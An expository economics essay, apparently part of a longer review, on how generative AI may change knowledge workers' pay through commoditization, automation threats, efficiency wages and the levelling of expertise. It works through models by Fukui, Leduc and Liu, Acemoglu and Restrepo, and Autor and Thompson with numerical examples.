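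Most early experiments measured short pieces of work that nobody had to rely on. A law firm's contracts must be reliable, and much of a lawyer's value may lie in how she revises the draft.

Suppose one in five AI drafts contains a serious error, and two lawyers work from the same drafts. One catches 90 per cent of these errors and the other 30 per cent, so the first sends out a flawed contract 2 per cent of the time and the second 14 per cent. If a better model makes a serious error in only one draft in twenty, these figures fall to 0.5 and 3.5 per cent. The second lawyer is still seven times as likely to send out a flawed contract, but the gap has shrunk from 12 percentage points to 3. Whether the second lawyer is now an acceptable substitute for the first depends on how much a flawed contract costs. Firms may also use better models for harder work, which would push the error rate back up.

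Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Last Mile* that people will always have to evaluate and audit AI output and handle exceptions, because tasks and standards keep changing. This follows from their model, which assumes that only human labour can do this upkeep. If AI can check AI output, as programmers' automated tests already partly do, the difference between the two lawyers could shrink further.

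A study would have to separate lasting differences between people from luck before it could show that AI makes it matter less who does the work. One way is to give each person several tasks. If each grade is the sum of a person's usual level and luck, and the spread of each is the same from task to task, the correlation between grades on two tasks is the share of the variation in grades that comes from lasting differences between people.

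Among the early experiments, Noy and Zhang's comes closest to testing whether some people are consistently better at working with generative AI. The drop in correlation from 0.41 to 0.14 shows that skill at writing unaided mattered less once people had ChatGPT. But the ChatGPT group used the tool for only the second of their two texts, and testing for consistent differences would require each person to use it at least twice. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) argues that skill with the tool is tacit and unevenly spread. This skill could make little difference in Noy and Zhang's experiment, where editing added nothing measurable, but it can matter more when someone directs an agent for hours.

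The study would also have to judge the work after people had checked it, and by its results, such as whether the software needed repair or the client came back. At Alibaba, ratings alone would have overstated the levelling. The study would also have to follow people in their own firms, where knowing the client or the old software matters too.

A more direct test would measure what firms lose when workers leave, rather than rely on grading. Bloesch and colleagues measured what Danish firms lost when an employee died. If AI has made professionals easier to replace, firms that use it heavily should now lose less after such a death than similar firms that do not.

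## How interchangeable workers lose bargaining power

If AI made two analysts' reports equally good, the analysts' pay would fall only if their employer's alternatives to employing them improved by more than their own prospects elsewhere. The fullest theory of when that happens comes from Fukui and colleagues, who call the process the commoditization of labour. Employers come to see workers as interchangeable, so they give more weight to price and less to personal skill.

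They developed the theory to explain pay in low-wage American service jobs, and they never mention AI in their paper. Some of the theory's assumptions fit lawyers and programmers poorly.

### Standardized tasks and know-how

A job in the model consists of many small tasks, and a person performs all of them. Some results depend on the worker's know-how, like a coffee that a barista makes by hand. Others depend on the firm's technology, like a coffee from a push-button machine. Let s be the share of tasks that the firm has standardized, z the quality of its technology, and m the worker's match quality, meaning her aptitude for this particular job. The job's output is

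p = z^s × m^(1−s).

Output depends only on the worker when s is 0 and only on the technology when s is 1, in which case anyone can do the job equally well. Steinsson worked at McDonald's in the 1990s and recalls that salting the hamburger was the only step in preparing a meal that took real skill, which would put s close to 1.

If one worker's match quality is twice another's, she produces 41 per cent more when s is 0.5 but only 7 per cent more when s is 0.9. The AI experiments measured this kind of performance compression.

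Standardizing a task raises output only if the firm's technology does it better than the worker would, so a firm with poor technology loses by standardizing, while one with very good technology gains a lot. When firms in Fukui and colleagues' model can choose how much to standardize, those with the best technology standardize most.

### Why firms become less choosy

Workers and vacant jobs take time to find each other. When they meet, both learn how good the match is, and the firm either hires the worker or keeps looking. The model assumes that a job survives when its holder leaves, because the firm has already built the outlet or bought the equipment. An empty position is worth something because someone else can fill it, and its value per year is the employer's fallback, V.

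The firm hires anyone whose output exceeds U + V, which is the same as saying that the surplus must be positive. The lowest acceptable match quality, m*, therefore solves

z^s × (m*)^(1−s) = U + V.

Suppose a firm's technology has a quality of 100 and its applicants have a match quality of either 100 or 50. Weaker applicants are always available, but a stronger one takes a year to find. Either would cost 60 a year and stay for four years. A firm that waits for a stronger applicant makes a profit of 40 a year in four years out of every five, or 32 a year on average.

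| Share of tasks standardized (s) | Output of the weaker applicant | Yearly profit from hiring the weaker applicant | Yearly profit from holding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 71 | 11 | 32 |
| 0.63 | 77 | 17 | 32 |
| 0.90 | 93 | 33 | 32 |

When s is 0.9, the firm no longer waits. As s approaches 1, the profit from hiring whoever turns up approaches 40, the most the firm could earn from its best worker. That worker then has little to bargain with, because the firm would lose almost nothing if she left.

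This example holds pay at 60, but in the model firms also choose what to offer. A better offer attracts more applicants and fills the job sooner. The most profitable offer gives workers a fraction b of the expected surplus, as in the bargaining formula, but here b is the percentage rise in meetings between workers and firms when the number of job seekers rises by one per cent. Fukui and colleagues set b at 0.5. They get similar results when workers and firms bargain instead, as many skilled staff do.

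### The employer's fallback in the markdown

Fukui and colleagues add the employer's fallback to the ordinary monopsony formula for the wage markdown. With e for the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, it becomes

(p − V − w) / w = 1/e.

Here p and w are averages across the firm's workers. For a given output and elasticity, a better fallback means a lower wage.

In the base case, with p = 100, U = 60, V = 10 and a wage of 75, the left side is 15/75, so the elasticity e is 5. The full markdown is 33 per cent, of which 20 points come from the elasticity and 13 from the employer's fallback, V. If V rises to 20, the wage falls to 70 and the markdown rises to 43 per cent, with 14 points from the elasticity and 29 from the fallback.

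The elasticity has risen from 5 to 7 because a wage close to the outside option gives workers little reason to prefer this employer. The employer is keeping more of what the worker produces, but an economist who measured only the elasticity would conclude that it had become less powerful. Checking this against data is complicated because the elasticity in the formula holds the firm's hiring standard and number of vacancies fixed, and many published estimates do not.

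### Higher output and lower pay

The main results concern firms with very good technology. Once s is high enough, further standardization raises their output per worker and lowers both their average wage and their labour share. A worker's average rent in the model is

w − U = b × (1 − s)/β × p,

where β is larger when exceptional matches are rarer. The rent shrinks with 1 − s, the share of the job that still depends on know-how. If s rises from 0.5 to 0.63, that share falls from 0.5 to 0.37, and output per worker would have to rise by 35 per cent to keep the rent unchanged.

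Unlike broader standardization, better technology raises the wage. If z rises while s stays the same, each empty job costs the firm more, so it pays more to fill jobs faster. The labour share still falls, since output rises by more than the wage. A new AI model could do both at once, by improving the tasks a firm has already standardized and letting it standardize others. The theory does not determine which effect on pay would be larger.

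In the base case, suppose standardization raises output from 100 to 110 and the employer's fallback from 10 to 30. The surplus then falls from 30 to 20 and the wage from 75 to 70, so the labour share drops from 75 to 64 per cent even though the worker produces more.

To estimate the size of these effects, Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to the American economy of 1980. They set s at 0.5 for every firm, by convention rather than from measurement, and chose other values to match the sizes of firms and the higher pay at large ones. Then they let firms invest in standardization, and set its cost so that the share of total employment at firms with at least 10,000 employees would rise by 4.3 percentage points, as it did between 1980 and 2023.

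In this exercise, the largest firms raise s from 0.5 to about 0.63, while smaller firms hardly change theirs. Output per worker at the largest firms rises by more than 25 per cent, but this is too little to protect the rent, and their average wage falls by about 8 per cent. In a finer breakdown by size, the pay premium of the biggest firms over the smallest falls from more than 50 per cent to about 30 per cent. The actual premium fell from almost 60 per cent in the 1980s to about 20 per cent in the 2010s, so the model reproduces roughly half the drop.

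That is a fair test, because the researchers did not use the drop to set the cost of standardizing. They also tried a rival explanation, in which the best firms simply became more productive, but it made the premium grow. However, nobody observed s rising to 0.63. That is the value at which large firms in the model grow as much as they did in reality.

In the model, standardized jobs at highly productive firms pay less but are easier to get, so applying for them is no less attractive. Someone with a one in five chance of a job that pays 15 above her outside option gains 3 on average from applying. If the chance rises to one in two and the premium falls to 10, she gains 5.

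### When rival employers can also hire more easily

The single-firm results largely assume the third premise of the argument about AI, that the employer's fallback improves more than the worker's outside option, U. Fukui and colleagues change one firm's technology and hold all other firms fixed, so U cannot change. Their proofs also concern firms so productive that U is negligible compared with output.

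If every firm standardizes, firms can replace workers more easily, but workers can also leave more easily. When McDonald's threatens to replace its staff, they can reply that Burger King would hire them. Fukui and colleagues show that if all firms are identical and there are as many jobs as workers, the labour share equals b regardless of how much firms standardize.

The table below applies their formulas to that case, using their values for b (0.5) and β (0.67). Output is set at 100 in every row to show how the two sides divide it.

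| Share of tasks standardized (s) | Worker's outside option (U) | Employer's fallback (V) | Surplus | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 74.6 | 50 |
| 0.63 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 55.2 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 14.9 | 50 |

The worker's rent falls from about 37 to 7, but her wage stays at 50 because her outside option has improved by the same amount. She and her employer can easily replace each other. Her pay could still change if standardization changed how much she produced.

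The same thing can happen in the base case, where the wage was 70 with p = 110 and V = 30. If U also rises, from 60 to 70, the surplus is 10 and the wage returns to 75. Her labour share recovers only to 68 per cent because output has grown. Better offers elsewhere could not restore it fully, because the employer would replace her rather than pay more than 80, which is 73 per cent of output.

Rival employers probably find it easier to hire after a job becomes simpler. Fukui and colleagues quote a study of retail warehouses in which a system of spoken instructions cut training from two or three weeks to two or three days. Shorter training makes a warehouse worker cheaper to replace, but it also means she can be fully productive at another warehouse by the end of the week. Likewise, an associate who changes law firms might need less time to learn the new firm's templates if software supplies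 them.

When firms differ, workers lose again on average. Firms that standardize more tend to fill their vacancies faster and pay out a smaller share of their output, so employment shifts towards them and the economy's labour share falls. The outcome for knowledge workers therefore depends partly on how evenly AI spreads. Walmart owns its logistics systems, whereas a small accounting firm can rent the same AI model as a large one. If most firms get similar results from similar tools, the case of identical firms is the better guide. The less favourable case, in which firms differ, is the better guide if the largest firms get much better results by combining AI with their own records.

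The model also leaves out lasting differences in skill. All workers in the model are the same before they meet a firm, and someone who suits one job badly may suit the next one well. But a lawyer keeps her skill when she changes firms. If AI lets average lawyers draft nearly as well as excellent ones, rival firms will also pay less for excellence, and the excellent lawyer's outside option may fall while the average lawyer's rises. If U fell from 60 to 50 in the base case, with p = 110 and V = 30, the wage would be 65. So the reply about Burger King is more reassuring for average professionals than for the best ones.

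### When an empty job is worth little

The results about employers' power also depend on the assumption that jobs are durable. In an appendix, Fukui and colleagues assume instead that a position disappears almost at once if nobody fills it, which makes V zero. As standardization increases, the labour share then rises and output per worker falls.

The average wage still falls. A firm with no fallback hires anyone who can produce more than their outside option, U, so the least suitable person hired produces about U. As know-how matters less, the most suitable people exceed U by less, so average output falls towards U and the wage falls with it. At the calibrated values, with U held fixed, raising s from 0.5 to 0.63 would cut the wage by about 35 per cent while raising the labour share from 63 to 72 per cent. A fall in pay is therefore weak evidence that employers have gained power unless the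 labour share has fallen too.

Many knowledge jobs are durable, meaning the position keeps its value after the worker leaves. A hospital that loses its payroll analyst still has a payroll to run. Fukui and colleagues cite research showing that much hiring replaces people who have left. But if a client hires a consultancy because of one partner and cancels when she leaves, her position is worth little without her, and she has not been commoditized in the paper's sense.

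In *Discussion of “The Commoditization of Labor”*, presented at a conference in May 2026, the economist Seula Kim (2026) raised the question of durable jobs and noted that the model does not let workers look for another job while employed. Workers in the model leave at a fixed rate, regardless of pay. Kim argued that in reality standardization may make staff easier to replace but also more likely to leave, so a firm would have to weigh cheaper hiring against a less stable workforce.

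Workers in this model cannot use a rival's offer to get better terms, though many workers in Caldwell, Haegele and Heining's German survey did. This omission matters more for professionals than for the paper's warehouse staff.

Kim next objected that replacing people may remain expensive. Suppose the base case's V of 30 is a replacement's value when hiring and training are free. Jäger and colleagues' lowest estimate of the cost of replacing someone is 65 per cent of annual salary. For a worker who earns 75, that is about 49, or 12 a year if the new person stays for four years. V would then be 18, and the wage would be 76, slightly more than before standardization. AI that improves a replacement's work without speeding up hiring and training may have little effect on the wage.

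Jäger and colleagues also estimate that each extra hire costs more when a firm is already hiring a lot. A firm that could easily replace one programmer might struggle to replace ten at once, even if their code looked alike.

### How direct the evidence is

Kim's main criticism of the evidence was that Fukui and colleagues do not measure standardization. The pay premium at large firms might be falling for other reasons, such as better benefits, which let firms attract people with lower pay, or technology that makes staff easier to monitor. Kim suggested checking whether markdowns grew more in industries that standardized more, and whether standardized firms fill vacancies faster and lose staff more often.

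The paper offers some evidence on the cost of hiring, which should be lower where firms are less choosy. In surveys by the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional association, the median cost of a hire at firms with more than 5,000 employees was about a third of that at firms with fewer than 100. The surveys cover only members who chose to answer, and large firms may recruit cheaply for other reasons, such as being well known. A separate estimate, which divides each industry's spending on the pay of human resources staff by the number of people it hires, is $71 a hire in hotels and restaurants, $199 in retail and $732 in health care and social assistance. These figures suggest that workers are easiest to replace in the low-wage services that the theory was meant to explain.

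Kim also asked whether the large-firm premium had fallen most for workers in routine or low-skilled jobs. Bloesch and colleagues cite research that nearly answers this. In the United States, all kinds of workers used to earn more at large firms, but in recent decades the premium nearly disappeared for people without a degree, while graduates still earned high wages there. This fits the idea that large firms standardized their simpler jobs. It also suggests that, before generative AI, whatever was reducing the premium had little effect on graduates.

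Bloesch and colleagues note that firms have an incentive to make jobs less specific, for example by training colleagues to do one another's work. AI might make this cheaper. Siddiq and Zhang tested for commoditization on the freelance platform Upwork and knew of no earlier test in a real labour market.

### What distinguishes it from monopsony and automation

An ordinary monopsonist can pay less because its workers have few good alternatives. Other jobs may be far away or involve work they would dislike. To hire more staff, it must raise pay, but a standardizing firm can grow while paying less because it accepts applicants it would once have turned away.

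The two theories also make different predictions about what happens when national chains open in more American towns. As the chains spread, national employment became more concentrated in large firms, but workers in many towns had more employers to choose from. Under the ordinary theory, markdowns should have shrunk. Fukui and colleagues cite a detailed monopsony model by Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey in which changes in local concentration should have raised labour's share of American income by 4 percentage points, but the actual share fell. Commoditization can account for this because a chain that standardizes its jobs gains a better fallback even while its workers gain more local employers.

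Generative AI makes commoditization harder to distinguish from automation than it is in the model, where firms that standardize fill their vacancies faster and employ more people. A café with a coffee machine still needs someone to press the button and hand over the cup, even if any worker will do. The people in Noy and Zhang's experiment who handed in ChatGPT's text almost unedited did little more than press a button. In a job like that, the employer's fallback depends much more on the price and quality of the software than on who else has applied.

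## The threat of automation and the loss of premium pay

If software can do a whole job, an employer can gain from it in pay talks without installing it. In the base case, with p = 100, U = 60 and a wage of 75, the employer's fallback of 10 came from hiring someone else. Suppose a machine comes on the market that would leave the employer with 25 a year after all its costs. The employer would choose the better alternative, so the fallback V rises to 25 and the surplus shrinks from 30 to 15.

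| Machine's yearly worth to the employer | Surplus | Wage | Who does the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 30 | 75 | Worker |
| 25 | 15 | 67.5 | Worker |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | Either |
| More than 40 | None | None | Machine |

When the machine is worth 25, the employer makes 32.5 by keeping the worker at the lower wage, so she stays.

### A threat the employer never carries out

*Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) builds this idea into a model of the American economy. Each quarter, a firm with an unfilled job learns what it would cost to automate it. The firm automates the job if the cost is less than the value of an automated job minus the value of a vacancy. Otherwise it looks for a worker, and when it finds one, they split the surplus equally.

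Firms in the main version of this model never replace a worker they have already hired. But if she left, the firm might be able to automate her job, and that possibility makes the vacancy worth more. If the firm would then have an even chance of finding a machine worth 40, and would otherwise hire a replacement worth 10, its fallback would be worth 25 on average. Her wage would be 67.5 even if no suitable machine ever turned up.

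Leduc and Liu wanted to explain why American wages move so little over the business cycle when unemployment and vacancies move a lot. In their model, workers are scarce in a boom and should be able to ask for more, but automation also becomes more attractive, which restrains their pay. They fitted the model to American data from 1985 to 2018. When they held the probability of automation constant, vacancies per unemployed person varied 36 per cent less, relative to wages, than in the full model.

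In their model, the threat of automation makes wages lower than they would otherwise be, but wages do not always fall. When automation technology improves, productivity rises more than wages, so the labour share drops. Firms also create more vacancies, because an empty job that they might automate is worth more to them, and unemployment falls.

The table above holds U at 60, so it leaves this out. If new vacancies raised U to 65 while the machine was worth 25, the wage would be 70. But if other employers bought the same machine instead of hiring, U might fall to 55 and the wage to 65. Automation is less likely than standardization to improve her prospects elsewhere, because employers who buy the machine have no job to offer her.

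### When the threat is credible

The machine's worth of 25 is what remains after several costs. It might break down like this:

| | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the machine's output | 75 |
| Software, and staff time spent checking its work | −25 |
| Expected cost of errors, including legal claims | −15 |
| Cost of changing over, spread across several years | −10 |
| Left for the employer | 25 |

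If the expected cost of errors doubled to 30, the machine would be worth 10, no more than a human replacement, and the wage would stay at 75. The same would happen if the output were worth 60 instead of 75. For lawyers or accountants, the cost of errors is probably the hardest of these figures to estimate, because a firm is responsible to its client for a flawed contract whether a person or a machine drafted it.

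The cost of checking AI output depends partly on the pay of the people who can do it. In one version of Leduc and Liu's model, automated production needs skilled workers. Their pay rises in a boom, which makes automation more expensive and weakens the threat to less skilled workers. Similarly, a law firm that needs a senior lawyer to check AI drafts can threaten its juniors with automation more easily than its seniors.

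Switching to automation also takes time. If the machine took a year to set up and then lasted three years, it would be worth 18.75 a year on average instead of 25, and the wage would be about 70.6. Leduc and Liu found that a delay of one quarter made almost no difference, but automation has often taken longer. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, cites research on Dutch firms in which automation took five years to displace workers.

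The employer's threat to replace her with a machine may also be a bluff. At a wage of 75 it already makes 25 from the worker, so a machine worth 25 would leave it no better off. The Nash formula lowers her wage anyway, because it treats V as what the employer gets whenever talks break down. In some other bargaining models, the two sides take turns making offers and either can walk away, and an alternative matters only if it beats the deal on the table. Her wage would then stay at 75 until the machine was worth more than 25, and after that it would fall by 1 for each further rise of 1, reaching 70 at 30 and 60 at 40. Mediocre AI would therefore have no effect on her wage, but once AI was nearly good enough to replace her, each improvement would lower her wage by twice as much as the Nash formula implies.

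### Why firms automate jobs that pay a premium

So far the wage has been free to fall, which keeps the worker in her job. Often it can't fall, because of a union agreement, a licensing rule, or the firm's fear that people will work less hard for less money. Suppose the wage is stuck at 75 and the machine is worth 30 to the employer. The employer makes only 25 from the worker, so it installs the machine and she falls back on her outside option of 60. If they could have agreed on a wage of 65, each would have been 5 better off.

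Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, study an economy where some jobs pay a fixed premium, or rent, over what their workers could earn elsewhere. For example, two tasks might employ workers who could all earn 60 elsewhere. One task pays 60 and the other pays 81, and a machine can do either for 70. Firms automate only the second task. The firm saves 11 but the worker loses 21, a combined loss of 10. Automation therefore tends to remove jobs that pay a premium, and the people who held them move to jobs that don't.

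To see whether this had happened, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 500 groups of Americans from 1980 to 2016, defining the groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated how much of the fall in each industry's labour share robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery could explain, and used this to estimate how many tasks each group had lost to automation. They assumed firms automated only routine tasks.

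If the theory is right, the lowest-paid members of a group earn no rent, and automation lowers their pay only by reducing demand for the group's labour. Better-paid members also lose premium jobs, so their pay should fall further. The data showed this pattern. When automation took over a further 10 percentage points of a group's tasks, pay at the group's 30th percentile fell by about 15 per cent relative to other groups, and average pay fell by almost 4 per cent more. The losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles.

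Acemoglu and Restrepo infer that the lost jobs had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers could have earned elsewhere, and that losing this premium explains about a fifth of the relative fall in exposed groups' pay. As a separate test, they looked at industries and occupations that pay similar people unusually well, where few workers quit and those who lose their jobs lose a lot of income. Exposed groups had moved out of these jobs more than other groups.

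Some jobs pay more because they are unpleasant, so losing one is less of a loss. When the researchers adjusted for this, using a 1977 survey of working conditions, their estimate of the lost premium fell from 37 to 28 per cent. Differences in skill are harder to rule out as an explanation. Their method allows for differences in general ability within a group, but if the better-paid members had a skill that was valuable only in the automated tasks, their pay would also have fallen further, even if they had earned no rent. Knowledge workers often have such skills, so it may be hard to tell whether a fall in their pay reflects lost rent or a less valuable skill.

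The estimated premium per lost task was similar for people with and without a college degree, although graduates lost far fewer tasks. People with postgraduate degrees lost few of their tasks. Professionals therefore kept most of their rents through four decades of automation, perhaps mainly because the machines of the time could not do their work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also calculate that moving people out of well-paid jobs cancelled out 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation over the period. In their model, those workers produced more in the jobs they lost than they did afterwards. If wages had been free to fall, as in Leduc and Liu's model, many of them would have kept those jobs at lower pay, and less of the productivity gain would have been lost.

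### When adequate work becomes easy

Employers also pay premiums to encourage care that they cannot check. A worker who earns more than she could elsewhere has something to lose if her work turns out badly. Economists call such pay an efficiency wage. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) examines how efficiency wages change when AI makes adequate work easier.

Suppose an analyst's report is worth 100 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Careful work always produces a good report, and adequate work produces one four times in five. The employer can't see how carefully the analyst worked, so it pays her only for good reports. Measured in the same units as her pay, careful work takes 20 in effort and adequate work takes 10. Being careful raises her chance of getting paid by 20 percentage points but takes 10 more in effort, so she will be careful only if the wage for a good report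 is at least 50.

Now AI cuts the effort of careful work to 18 and the effort of adequate work to 4. The extra effort that care requires rises from 10 to 14, so the wage that makes care worthwhile rises to 70. The employer could instead accept adequate work and pay a flat wage just high enough to keep the worker. The table assumes her outside option is worth 28 to her after effort.

| | Before AI | With AI |
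|---|---|---|
| Wage needed for careful work | 50 | 70 |
| Employer's profit from careful work | 50 | 30 |
| Wage needed for adequate work | 38 | 32 |
| Employer's average profit from adequate work | 42 | 48 |

The employer pays 50 for careful work before AI and 32 for adequate work with AI. Fahn and colleagues call the first a good job and the second a bad job. After subtracting effort, the analyst gets 28 instead of 30, and the employer makes 48 instead of 50, so both are worse off even though AI has made both kinds of work easier. Banning AI may not prevent this, because the employer often can't tell when someone has used a chatbot.

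If the analyst's outside option were worth 50 instead of 28, the employer would have to pay 70 to attract her even before AI. That pay would also be enough to keep her careful after AI arrives, so she would keep the good job at the same pay, and her work would become a little easier. In the model, bad jobs therefore spread where workers have poor alternatives. As they spread, those alternatives get worse, because leaving a bad job is less attractive when many other firms also offer bad jobs. This makes it easier for the remaining firms to switch.

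The result depends on AI saving more effort on adequate work than on careful work. Fahn and colleagues support this assumption with experiments such as Noy and Zhang's, but those experiments are evidence about ability more than effort.

AI might also help employers check whether work is done carefully. In the example, an employer who could verify this would require careful work and pay 46, just enough to cover the analyst's effort and match her outside option. She would still work carefully but would lose her premium.

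The model also assumes the employer has all the bargaining power, and it ignores careers. A junior consultant who hopes to become a partner has reasons other than this month's pay to be careful. Fahn and colleagues expect good jobs to survive more often where workers have more bargaining power, because the employer then keeps less of what it saves by cutting rents. They have not tested the model on data.

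### Tests on robots and computers

The effect of the threat of automation is hard to separate from the effect of automation itself, because both grow as machines get cheaper. Leduc and Liu compared American industries from 1985 to 2019, using the price of computers and a McKinsey estimate of how much of each industry's work machines could do. When computers got cheaper, pay fell slightly in the more automatable industries relative to the others. Their estimates imply that if computer prices halved, relative pay in an industry with 10 percentage points more automatable work would fall by about 0.01 per cent in the same quarter and about two thirds of 1 per cent in the long run. The result was only weakly significant, and it lost significance once they accounted for union membership. Some of the fall in pay may also have come from machines that firms actually bought.

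Arnoud's unpublished paper *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (2019) combined a large American household survey with an index of how easy each occupation is to automate. He found that the possibility of automation lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the technology. It also reduced how much people's pay rose with experience in their occupation, which matters for skilled workers because much of their premium comes with experience.

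Arnoud found a larger effect where unions were stronger. Union members may have had more premium pay to lose, or the threat of automation may matter most where workers bargain, since an employer that sets pay unilaterally has less need for such a threat.

Byambasuren measured the wage markdown directly at German manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2018. Workers at the average plant received 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in, a markdown of 27 per cent. Because only about 7 per cent of manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, Byambasuren measured the threat by how many car-industry robots each district was likely to have, given its mix of industries. To separate the effect of robots from that of local economic conditions, the study used variation in robot adoption in six other European countries.

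On average, robots had no detectable effect on markdowns. Byambasuren split the data by type of worker, by East and West Germany, and by whether union coverage was above or below the national median. Among routine workers in East German districts with low union coverage, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised the markdown by about 5 percentage points. In districts with high coverage, the estimate for routine workers was about a tenth as large and not significant.

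This result fits the theory well, because East German workers have fewer employers to choose from and are reluctant to move west, and weak unions give them little protection. But it is one clear result among twelve subgroups, and one could appear by chance in that many comparisons. The result held under several changes of method. When Byambasuren added robots from other industries, the estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant under the stricter of two tests.

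Arnoud measured wages, while Byambasuren measured the gap between wages and what workers produce, so they may disagree about unions less than they seem to. If a union raises pay by 10 and the threat of automation then takes back 5, its members have lost more than non-members but are still better paid. Unions may also have had different effects in the two countries, with American unions winning premiums that automation then threatened and German unions stopping employers from using the threat.

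### From the factory to the office

None of these studies included a machine that could do much of a professional's work. McKinsey's estimate put education, professional services and management among the least automatable parts of the economy, and manufacturing, transport and hospitality among the most. The closest match to knowledge workers in Byambasuren's study is people in non-routine cognitive jobs. For them, the average estimate was a slight fall in markdowns, too small to distinguish from zero. They already had larger markdowns than routine workers, receiving about 62 cents of each extra euro they generated compared with 77, so something other than robots had given employers power over them.

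The theory probably applies to generative AI better than the estimates do. Small firms that could never have afforded a robot can threaten to automate with a rented AI model. The worker can also test the threat by trying the same model on her own work and seeing how much it gets wrong.

Managers can see whether a robot has made a good weld, but much office work is hard to check, so they may misjudge how well an AI model does it. If they overrate the model, they may cut pay or jobs more than its performance justifies. If they are unsure how good it is and fear a lawsuit, the threat of automation may have little effect even when the model is good.

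## Expertise as a barrier that keeps competitors out

Competition from other people, as well as from machines, can hold down a professional's pay, and the number of competitors depends on how hard the job is to learn. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) compare American school crossing guards, who earn about $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both prevent collisions, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A school short of guards could use teachers, parents or even controllers, but an airport could not use crossing guards as controllers.

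Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that expertise is well paid only if it is needed for valuable work and few people have it. A new technology can make that expertise unnecessary or more common.

When AI lets more people do a job, those who already do it become easier to replace. Their outside options may also get worse, as when average lawyers catch up with an excellent one.

### Which tasks the machine takes

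Whether automation lets newcomers into an occupation depends on which tasks it removes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models an economy where anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. Each occupation combines easy and hard tasks, and each worker must do all the tasks that machines cannot, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can do the job.

Suppose expertise runs from 0 to 10, with equal numbers of people at every level. A job whose hardest task is at level 7 is open to 30 per cent of them. If software takes over every task above level 4, the job is open to 60 per cent, and the newcomers push pay down. If software takes over only the tasks below level 4, the job is still open to 30 per cent, but they spend more time on work few others can do, so their pay rises. Autor and Thompson expect employment to grow when a job becomes easier to enter and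 to shrink, relative to other jobs, when it becomes more demanding.

In the full model, machines take over the easier skilled tasks first, then the harder ones. As they take over an occupation's supporting tasks, its pay rises. When they take over its hardest task, only work that anyone can do is left, and pay falls at once to the level of unskilled jobs. Employment jumps at that point and then slowly shrinks. If this is right, a professional whose pay has risen because of AI may still be close to the point where it falls.

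Employers in the model have no bargaining power. They compete for workers and pay them the full value they add, so pay falls only because of newcomers. A skilled worker could therefore lose her premium even if the fourth premise, that employers use their advantage to hold pay down, were false.

### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of American occupations that both lost routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018.

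| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Basic bookkeeping | Checking stock against specifications, computing prices |
| Work that remained | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking, weighing |
| Employment | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

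In 1980 the inventory clerks earned more. A forecast based on exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that computers could do, would have predicted the same outcome for both occupations.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by measuring the expertise each required. They reasoned that people use a specialist word when it saves a long explanation, so a job description will contain specialist words where the job needs specialist knowledge. They scored each word by how rare it is and how predictable its subject is. "Elasticity" scores higher than "pernicious" because, although both are rare, "elasticity" is usually about economics and "pernicious" could appear in a text about almost anything. They averaged these scores over the tasks in government job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, and used software that compares the meaning of sentences to identify which tasks had disappeared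 and which were new.

The measure scores "mop" as a fairly expert word, even though it gives a low score to a physicist's task of devising tests for materials because the words are ordinary. Autor and Thompson partly corrected for this with a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. Managers' tasks remain a problem, because descriptions such as "prepare plans" are so vague that managerial jobs with higher scores tended to pay less. The measure probably also understates the expertise of other knowledge workers whose skill does not need technical vocabulary.

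Even so, the expertise measure predicts pay well. In 2018, an occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 36 per cent more, or about 18 per cent more after allowing for workers' education. Changes over time also fit the theory that fewer people can do a job when its tasks are harder. When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay grew about 1.8 per cent more than otherwise and its employment about 5 per cent less. By contrast, a 10 per cent increase in the number of tasks went with about 3 per cent more pay and 14 per cent more employment, because more tasks mean more demand for the occupation's workers.

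These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks from 1977 had disappeared. Relative to other occupations, pay later rose where losing those tasks would have raised expertise and fell where it would have lowered it. The corresponding pattern in employment appeared only after they left out four occupations, including telephone operators, where jobs had almost vanished. The theory assumes that every job keeps some work that machines cannot do, which may not be true of every job that generative AI affects.

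An occupation's average pay can also fall without anyone taking a pay cut. If the inventory jobs that existed in 1980 still paid $14.30 and the added ones paid $11.36, the average would be the $12.43 that Autor and Thompson report. They found signs of both lower pay for existing workers and the arrival of lower-paid ones, but their estimates were too imprecise to show how much each mattered.

### Tools that let newcomers in

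Acemoglu and colleagues sort new technologies into five categories by their effect on the value of expertise.

| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Automating | A robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls |
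| Task-creating | Fibre optics, which electricians must learn to install | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling | A device that reads blood oxygen through the skin | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall |

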